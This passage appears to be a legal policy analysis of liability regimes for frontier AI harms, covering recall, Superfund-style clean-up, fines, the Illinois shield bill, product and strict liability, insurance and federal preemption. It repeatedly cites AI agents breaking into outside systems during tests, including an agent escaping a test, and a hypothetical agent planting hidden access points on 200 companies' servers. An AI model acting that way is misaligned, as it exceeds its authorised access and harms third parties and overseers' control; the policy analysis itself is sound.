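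Neither power would have been available in the Medicare case unless the intrusion showed that a much larger attack was imminent. For smaller incidents, containment would remain the developer's decision.

### Correcting the cause

A developer that has contained an incident still has to find out why it happened, or it may happen again. OpenAI repaired its test system in early July 2026 and resumed testing, and the Hugging Face breach followed within days.

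Product recall law offers a model for this duty. In the United States, a company that learns of a possibly dangerous defect in a consumer product must notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours. If the company is unsure whether the information is serious enough to report, it may investigate first, but normally for no more than ten working days. The commission can then order the company to repair the product, replace it or refund the price.

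SB 53 could easily copy the limit on investigation by stating that a developer "discovers" an incident at the end of a fixed period of inquiry, even if it still has doubts. Counting from August 11, OpenAI's ten working days to validate the facts would have ended on August 25.

Recall should work better for a hosted model than for a toaster, because the developer can replace the faulty version for every user at once, while many owners of a recalled toaster never respond. It is harder, though, to tell whether the repair has worked. An engineer can see that a new heating element is sound, but training a model to stop breaking into websites may stop it only in situations similar to the training examples. A correction therefore needs its own test, preferably run by someone who did not design the correction.

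The FRONTIER Act partly provides for this, because after an incident the Under Secretary for AI Security could require a very large developer to obtain a new outside assessment, which could also check whether the developer had carried out earlier recommendations. The state laws don't provide for a new assessment. They require a large developer to follow the response procedure in its published plan, but that plan might commit it only to "review lessons learned".

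Recall is also limited because it protects only the people who own the product, and this matters more for AI than for household appliances. Services Australia was not OpenAI's customer in this incident. Replacing the model or refunding its price would not help an outsider whose system the model had entered.

### Cleaning up

Environmental law does protect outsiders. The main American statute on contaminated land is the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980 (CERCLA), often called Superfund. The government can order a responsible company to clean up a site, or clean it up itself and charge the company. The company generally has to pay even if it was careful and nobody was injured. CERCLA also makes companies pay to restore damaged natural resources, but it does not compensate people for illness or lost income.

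The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 puts similar duties on companies that spill oil. The company has to pay for lost profits, as described earlier, and once the government has named it as the source, it also has to advertise how people can make a claim. This puts part of the burden of finding victims on the polluter. The same rule would suit cyberattacks, because many victims do not know that they have been attacked or by whom.

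Suppose a developer's agent leaves hidden access points on the servers of 200 small companies. Each company needs $60,000 of expert work to find them and rebuild its systems, for a total of $12 million. No single company has lost enough to make a lawsuit clearly worthwhile, and the developer would probably not have to report the incident under SB 53. Under a polluter-pays rule, the developer would have to trace the 200 companies and pay for the work.

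Repairing compromised computers is much like cleaning up a polluted site. The damage is in identifiable places, the cost appears on an invoice, and the owner can often finish the job by changing every password and restoring the systems from copies made before the break-in. But while polluters often do the clean-up themselves, few victims would want the company whose agent broke in to have access to their servers again. The developer should therefore supply money and records, and the victim should choose who does the work. OpenAI says it is giving the affected Australian organizations technical information, which is easier to supply than money. Stolen data is harder to clean up than altered files, because the developer can delete its own copies, apart from any sealed as evidence, but cannot retrieve copies that have spread.

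Critics of CERCLA complain that companies spend years in court over who should pay. Many of those disputes concern old sites that dozens of companies used over decades. When a developer's own agent attacks someone during a test, only the developer is in the polluter's position. The analogy is weaker if a criminal directed the attack, because the criminal is then the obvious polluter and the developer is closer to a supplier. A legislature could avoid most disputes over who should pay by limiting the duty at first to intrusions that no outside user requested.

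Infrastructure is an intermediate case because only some of the harm can be repaired. A developer could pay to replace a utility's damaged transformer, but could not undo a region's three days without power.

For biological weapons, the analogy to environmental cleanup works only while the contamination stays in one place. After someone mailed anthrax to the U.S. Senate in 2001, the Environmental Protection Agency used its Superfund program to decontaminate offices on Capitol Hill, at a cost of about $27 million. The agency had a fixed site to clean because anthrax does not normally spread from person to person. A contagious virus moves with the people it infects, so public health agencies have to contain it. The developer has no skills to contribute to that work, and no payment can undo the deaths.

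A developer may still have a record of what the attacker asked the model to help make. Doctors need this record urgently because they could learn from it which pathogen to test for and whether the attacker had tried to make it resistant to drugs. A duty to search for the record and give it to health officials within hours would help the victims of an outbreak more than any duty modeled on clean-up.

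## Who pays, and under what standard of liability

A clean-up duty would cover the cost of rebuilding a server, but not compensation for a death or a year's lost income. Whether victims can recover those losses from the developer depends on the standard of liability, meaning what they must prove about the developer's conduct or product. Legislators and campaigners have proposed four approaches.

| Approach | Main texts and status | What a victim must prove |
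|---|---|---|
| Fines only | SB 53 (California), amended RAISE Act (New York), SB 315 (Illinois), all enacted | These laws give victims no claim, but ordinary law still applies |
| Shield | SB 3444 (Illinois, stalled bill) | That the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly |
| Fault or defect | Ordinary negligence law; AI LEAD Act (federal, pending bill); Future of Life Institute's product liability bill (model bill); revised Product Liability Directive (EU, enacted) | A careless act or a defective product, and that it caused the harm |
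| Strict liability for a dangerous activity | ARCH Act (model bill) | That the model caused the harm, and that the harm was large enough |

### Fines paid to the state

California allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (WGLT, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law's maximum penalty is $3 million. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that only the state attorney general can enforce it. A late amendment states that the law gives private citizens no new way to sue. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, which passed the House 110 to 0.

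The best argument for fines is that the state can collect them before anyone is hurt. Suppose a missing safeguard gives a developer's model a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If the state fined the developer that amount every year until it added the safeguard, the developer would bear the full cost of the risk while it could still pay. The state would not have to trace a disaster back to the model, because the fine would not depend on one having happened.

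Actual fines are far below this level. California's maximum fine for one violation is 1 percent of the expected harm in this example, and a developer whose safety plan never promised the safeguard might owe nothing. Disaster victims would also receive none of the money.

Enforcement by one public office is predictable and spares developers from weak lawsuits by people hoping for a settlement. But an attorney general has many other duties and may be reluctant to sue a large local employer. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has sued several AI companies, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that with Washington in gridlock, firms like his can act almost like "private attorneys general". He has a financial interest in this view, but private suits have often filled gaps in public enforcement.

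### The Illinois shield

Under SB 3444, a frontier developer that had published a safety protocol and a report on its model would have been liable for a critical harm only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it, according to PPC Land (2026). Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified that a "patchwork" of inconsistent state rules could create friction without improving safety much. Supporters of a liability shield can also argue that a developer facing unlimited liability for other people's crimes might withhold a useful model, and that protection from lawsuits gives it a reason to publish its safety work.

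The bill required little of developers in return for protection. Under the Illinois General Assembly text, a developer with a similar safety protocol could qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI had already signed. Other developers had to follow their protocol only "prior to the release" of the model, so a company that stopped monitoring the day after release might have kept its protection. A developer could also skip the documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference in capability or risk from a model it had already evaluated.

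The shield would not have covered recklessness, and a company that released a model knowing it gave expert help with nerve agents, without adding safeguards, would probably have been reckless. The shield mattered most for a company that should have noticed a danger but did not, which is the ordinary case in negligence. It covered only developers, so families could still have sued a hospital that used the model, even though the hospital could not have inspected it.

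Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, objected that developers need the threat of liability as a reason to worry about these risks. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI project said that 90 percent of people the group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The question's wording may have encouraged that answer, since few people like the idea of exempting any industry.

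The bill's sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, wrote in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to contain sweeping liability relief. The Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee in May, and it will lapse when the current legislature's term ends in January 2027. Even if it had passed, its liability shield would have ended once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements, such as those in the FRONTIER Act.

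### Careless conduct and defective products

Without a new statute, most victims have to rely on negligence. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI companies under current law if they consider AI socially useful. A claimant would have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is difficult while norms of good practice are still forming. Calo added that negligence liability had still pushed companies toward better computer security. Claims may become easier with time. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) points out that each hacking incident by an AI agent makes the next one easier to call foreseeable.

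Product liability focuses on the model rather than the company's conduct. Senator Josh Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car that injures a child, whose parents can sue the maker (Sen. Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). Courts have begun to accept the comparison for some AI. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case over a teenager's suicide, the court let a claim proceed on the basis that a chatbot app could be a product. That preliminary ruling concerned a consumer app, so it does not settle how courts would treat a frontier model that another company reaches over the internet.

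The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would make every AI system a product under federal law. A claimant could sue a developer over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defective condition that made it unreasonably dangerous. The bill's definition of "design" includes unexpected skills and behaviors, so a developer could not argue that it never designed its model to hack.

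A claimant who alleges careless design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative existed. The patient injured in the hospital attack could point to a filter without the gap that the attacker used. The bill drops this requirement if the design was "manifestly unreasonable".

The bill may also let claimants avoid the requirement to prove an alternative design. A developer is strictly liable for a defective condition even if it "exercised all possible care", and the text on alternative designs refers only to the careless-design ground. A claimant could therefore describe the missing filter as a defective condition and try to avoid proving either carelessness or an alternative. Congress should decide whether it wants that result, because the two grounds would lead to very different trials.

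Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces part of the bill to a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that generally favors limits on lawsuits. Most of the bill is conventional, but it goes further than ordinary law on financial loss. It defines harm to include "financial or reputational injury", so the hairdresser who lost three days' income in the power cut might have a claim. It is less clear whether the power company would, because the bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but its list of those who can sue mentions only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals.

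Senator Marsha Blackburn used similar liability rules in the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft she released in March 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) notes that this draft too would excuse claimants from proving an alternative design when the original was manifestly unreasonable. The AI Agent Accountability Act would likewise hold developers liable for inadequate safeguards against hacking.

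The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for the states, has no minimum number of victims, unlike the institute's ARCH Act. It would leave each state's tests for a defect in place and add factors for judges to consider, such as the quality of testing and whether a person could realistically have stopped the model. For example, an emergency switch would not protect a developer from liability if it took ten minutes to reach and the agent finished its attack in two.

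This bill would also help claimants obtain evidence. Developers would have to keep logs and test results for six years, and a court could draw an adverse inference from missing records. New Jersey's pending bill A5607 would instead limit the retention of logs of chatbot conversations to two years to protect users' privacy (The Legal 500's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots As Products* (2026)). A state that passed both bills would need an exception to the two-year limit, perhaps for conversations that a monitoring system had flagged.

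New Jersey's bill would also make a provider responsible for injury to "a user" of its chatbot, which is too narrow for most safety harms. The patient in the attacked hospital, for example, never used the attacker's model. Representative Lori Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would address this gap by making it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm by their agents, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Her office released the discussion draft on October 7, 2026, the same day as Senator Cantwell's framework, according to *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026).

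Third parties can already sue for negligence. The obstacles are proving carelessness, obtaining the records and recovering purely financial loss, so a new statute helps them only to the extent that it removes one of these obstacles.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does not require proof of carelessness, and it allows courts to presume defect and causation in some cases. But only individuals can claim, and the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. After a three-day power cut, a household could claim for spoiled food if it proved that a defective AI system caused the outage, but a butcher or the power company would have to rely on national law.

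A developer can also defend itself by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though a member state may remove this defense. The test is what science in general could have revealed, so the defense does not help a company that was merely behind its competitors. The defense could matter a good deal for frontier models, because their makers cannot fully explain their behavior.

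Another weakness of product liability is that it usually begins with a sale or release. The directive does not cover a product its maker never put on the market, and the AI LEAD Act's design test applies "at the time of sale or distribution". Neither text clearly covers an internal model that breaks into another company during a test, as OpenAI's did. The victim would have to rely on negligence instead.

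### Strict liability and how much of an activity there should be

Tsalidis's ARCH Act would impose liability without fault, because it declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. It also covers models that are not yet on sale, so it could apply to an attack during a test if the harm was large enough.

A court might not reach this result by itself. American judges generally ask whether an activity remains highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care, and whether it is in common usage. Few companies train frontier models, which helps a claimant argue that the activity is uncommon. But the American Law Institute's restatement of tort law treats supplying electricity as common usage, even though one company may supply a whole town, because nearly every building is connected. A developer with hundreds of millions of users would make the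 same argument.

The economist Steven Shavell gave the main theoretical argument for strict liability in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). He distinguished the level of care (how carefully someone does something) from the level of activity (how much of it they do). A negligence court can ask whether a developer filtered dangerous requests, but it seldom asks whether the developer should have offered its agent to another industry. Under negligence, a careful developer pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it has no financial reason to consider that harm when deciding how far to expand.

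Suppose a developer can offer an agent to four groups of customers, and serving each group would cause an expected $30 million of harm to outsiders even with reasonable care. The developer would earn $90 million, $50 million, $20 million and $5 million from the four groups, before paying for any harm. Under negligence, a careful developer isn't liable for this harm, so it serves all four groups. It earns $165 million and outsiders lose $120 million, for a net gain of $45 million. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm, so it serves only the first two groups. It earns $140 million before paying for $60 million of harm, and the net gain rises to $80 million.

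The example assumes that the developer's profit equals everything its customers gain. If the third group gained another $25 million that the developer could not charge for, the total benefit would be $45 million and serving that group would be worthwhile. The developer would still refuse, because its $20 million profit would not cover $30 million of liability. Useful technologies often benefit people who never pay the company that made them, so strict liability could also discourage worthwhile activity.

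Shavell's argument also works best when victims can do nothing to protect themselves. People exposed to a new virus can do almost nothing, but a hospital can update its software and back up its records. It would have less reason to take these precautions if it expected the developer to pay for every successful attack. Courts can address this by reducing the damages awarded to a careless victim. The ARCH Act does not mention such a reduction, so a developer would have to persuade a court that the usual rule still applied.

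### When the harm is larger than the company

None of these rules can make a company pay more than it has. In the earlier example of a 0.1 percent annual chance of a $100 billion harm, the expected harm is $100 million a year. A developer worth $20 billion can lose at most that amount, so its expected cost is only $20 million a year. Victims or taxpayers bear the other $80 million. In practice, victims might receive even less than $20 billion after a disaster, because much of an AI company's value consists of future profits that the disaster would destroy.

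A company worth $1 trillion would face the full $100 million. The problem is therefore worst for smaller laboratories, and it gives large companies a reason to put their riskiest work in subsidiaries with few assets. The ARCH Act partly prevents this by making a parent liable if it exercises day-to-day managerial authority over the subsidiary's work on models, but it exempts passive investors.

Insolvency can make strict liability less effective than negligence. Shavell analyzed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a safeguard costing $15 million a year would cut the chance of the $100 billion harm from 0.1 to 0.05 percent.

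| | Yearly cost without the safeguard | Yearly cost with the safeguard | Is the safeguard worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | $100 million | $50 million of expected harm + $15 million = $65 million | Yes |
| Developer under strict liability | $20 million | $10 million of expected liability + $15 million = $25 million | No |
| Developer under negligence | $20 million | $0 of expected liability + $15 million = $15 million | Yes |

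Under strict liability, the safeguard reduces the developer's expected payments by only $10 million, because the developer would still lose everything if the disaster happened. Under negligence, the safeguard removes all liability, so buying it saves the developer $20 million.

This advantage depends on courts reliably identifying carelessness. If victims had only an even chance of proving that the safeguard was missing and that a careful company would have had it, the developer's expected cost without the safeguard would fall to $10 million, so it would not spend $15 million on it. If the safeguard cost $25 million, the developer would not adopt it even under a negligence rule, although it would still be worth $50 million to everyone together.

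In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes a way to recover the missing $80 million. He argues that if a disaster would be too large for anyone to pay for or insure, courts should charge the developer for the risk of it when that risk produces a smaller accident. They would do this through punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, without requiring proof that the developer was malicious or reckless.

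Suppose the same dangerous behavior also has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a $50 million accident. To make the developer face the missing $80 million, a court would award $4 billion ($80 million divided by 0.02) whenever that accident occurred. The developer could pay this, and the prospect of paying would give it a reason to reduce the larger risk in advance.

The constitutional objection is serious. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensatory award, and here they are 80 times that award. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harm to people outside the lawsuit. A defender of Weil's proposal could cite *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), where the court upheld an award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's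 scheme could have done far more damage. But that defendant acted in bad faith, unlike a careful developer held strictly liable.

The calculation also depends on probabilities that nobody can measure. If the chance of the disaster were 0.01 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the correct award would fall from $4 billion to $400 million, and each side could find experts to support its preferred figure. A legislature could reduce this problem by setting a schedule of awards in advance. It could also send most of the money to a public fund, since the victims of a $50 million accident have no particular claim to $4 billion.

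Finally, the method works only if a smaller accident comes first and reveals something about the larger risk. If an agent escapes from a test and breaks into a website, the incident is useful evidence about agents that might attack a power grid. But a biological attack might come without such a warning, so Weil's remedy could come too late to prevent it. A fine or a safety rule would not require an earlier accident.

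### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

Another response to insolvency is to require developers to carry insurance. They have little reason to buy enough voluntarily, because a company worth $20 billion that insures itself for $50 billion is partly paying to protect other people. If the law required $30 billion of cover on top of the developer's own assets, victims could recover up to $50 billion. If the insurer also reduced the premium when the developer installed the $15 million safeguard, the safeguard would save the developer $25 million a year under strict liability, so the developer would buy it.

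According to PPC Land, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Politico that compulsory insurance would be a "decent step" because it would encourage insurers to work out what the risks realistically are. *Insuring emerging risks*, a 2024 report on liability and insurance in the United States, predicts a growing market for insurance covering AI agents and cyberattacks and recommends strict liability for a subset of AI harms.

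The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes the pricing and underwriting of this exposure as unsettled. Insurers normally set prices using thousands of past claims, and there are none for a $100 billion AI disaster. They also prefer losses that occur independently, as most house fires do, but a flaw in a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day. If no insurer would sell the required amount of coverage, a duty to insure would effectively ban development.

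The ARCH Act neither requires insurance nor limits what a developer might owe. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs nuclear accidents in the United States, does both. A large nuclear plant must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to roughly $165 million for each of its reactors. Contributions from more than 90 reactors bring the total to about $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress has committed to considering what else to do for the victims.

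Insurance pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. That was within the first layer of cover, and no accident has yet required payment from the shared layer.

A similar arrangement for AI would give victims a known source of money, even if the responsible developer went bankrupt. The shared layer could also lead companies to watch one another, since each would help pay for a competitor's accident. Nuclear operators set up a body to inspect each other's plants after Three Mile Island.

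But there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors. Five companies sharing $16 billion would owe $3.2 billion each. To cover a $100 billion harm, they would owe $20 billion each, the entire value of the developer in the example. Sharing also weakens each company's incentive to prevent accidents. If the developer in the example paid only its equal share of a $16 billion pool, its expected cost would be $3.2 million a year, compared with $20 million without the pool. To correct this, the pool would have to charge risky developers much more than safe ones, which again requires someone to measure the risk.

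Weil told Politico that scientists have a reasonably clear idea of which rules prevent nuclear disasters, but that no such consensus exists for AI. If the government covered the worst AI risks without imposing comparable regulation, he said, it "would be like giving up on policy for mitigating those risks". On this view, developers should receive a cap on liability only in return for strict safety rules, which do not exist yet.

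### Whether compliance should be a defense

SB 3444 would have made a developer's compliance with safety laws almost a complete defense to lawsuits, while the ARCH Act would make it irrelevant. Under ordinary negligence law, a court may treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care but can still find that a careful company would have done more.

Under the U.S. Senate bill, a product that violates an applicable safety statute is automatically defective with respect to the risk that the statute addresses. If the product complies, the court may consider that but can still find a defect. Under the Future of Life Institute bill, compliance with regulations or industry standards does not "by itself" defeat a claim. The EU directive excuses a producer only if legal requirements caused the defect.

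The case for a stronger defense is that regulators can employ specialists to examine a model before anyone knows how it will turn out, while jurors see it after a disaster, when the danger looks obvious. A developer that doesn't know which precautions a jury will later expect may waste money on useless ones or withhold a good model. A defense would also give companies a reason to welcome regulation.

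This argument requires safety rules that set substantive requirements, and the American ones mostly require disclosure. The company that published its nerve-agent results honestly and released the model anyway probably complied with SB 53. If compliance were a defense, the company's own lenient plan would protect it from lawsuits by the families of the dead. Congress would create a similar problem if it made passing the FRONTIER Act's test of adequate precautions a defense, because a very useful model might pass without a safeguard that was plainly worth its cost.

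For ordinary products, Texas courts presume that a maker is not liable if the product met a mandatory federal safety standard for the risk in question. The claimant can defeat the presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the maker withheld information from the regulator. A similar rule for AI would protect a developer that had installed the security a regulator required, but a claimant could still defeat the presumption by proving that the developer had hidden a failed test from the regulator.

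### Whether federal law should displace state claims

The White House argued in its March 2026 legislative framework that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" because it is an interstate activity. This argument has some force for liability, because a developer cannot easily train a separate model for each state and so may have to follow the strictest state's rule everywhere. The ARCH Act's text goes as far as covering harm anywhere if the model was merely accessible from the enacting state, although constitutional limits on state courts would block some of those claims.

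On the other hand, carmakers have long sold the same cars in all 50 states, each with its own tort law. A uniform rule also doesn't help victims if it gives them no claim. None of the main federal bills on frontier safety would create a new claim against developers, so a broad bar on state liability would leave injured people with fewer claims than they have now.

The proposals differ mainly in what they would leave to the states:

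- The AI LEAD Act would displace state law only where the two conflict, and would let states give stronger protection.
- Blackburn's draft would displace certain state AI rules but also allow more protective state laws, according to Barnes & Thornburg.
- The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of models for three years. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, notes that it would have preserved general state law and state authority over a model from its deployment onward.

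Anthropic's position on overriding state laws has depended on what Congress would pass in their place. In June it argued that states should keep their full lawmaking power unless Congress passed a strong law of its own. The draft Anthropic circulated in October would override some state laws, The Straits Times reports.

A negligence claim would survive wording like that of the Great American draft, but the ARCH Act might not. The Act's central clause declares the "development, training, and release" of models abnormally dangerous, so a developer would argue that it specifically regulates development. A state would reply that the Act only requires payment for harm and does not tell anyone how to build a model.

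The U.S. Supreme Court has accepted versions of both arguments. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), it let a jury's punitive award stand after plutonium contaminated a worker, even though only the federal government regulates nuclear safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it rejected a patient's claim over a heart catheter that burst during surgery. Federal law barred states from adding "requirements" for medical devices with full federal approval, and the court read "requirements" to include duties under tort law. Congress can avoid this uncertainty by stating whether a limit on state AI requirements applies to compensation claims.

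It could also give developers some uniformity without taking away anyone's claim. Since 1988, the Price-Anderson Act has let the defendant or federal nuclear officials move lawsuits over a nuclear accident to the federal district court for the place where it happened. That court generally applies the state's liability rules, unless they conflict with the act. A similar rule for AI disasters would bring the lawsuits together and let one judge oversee the evidence, while families would keep their state-law claims.
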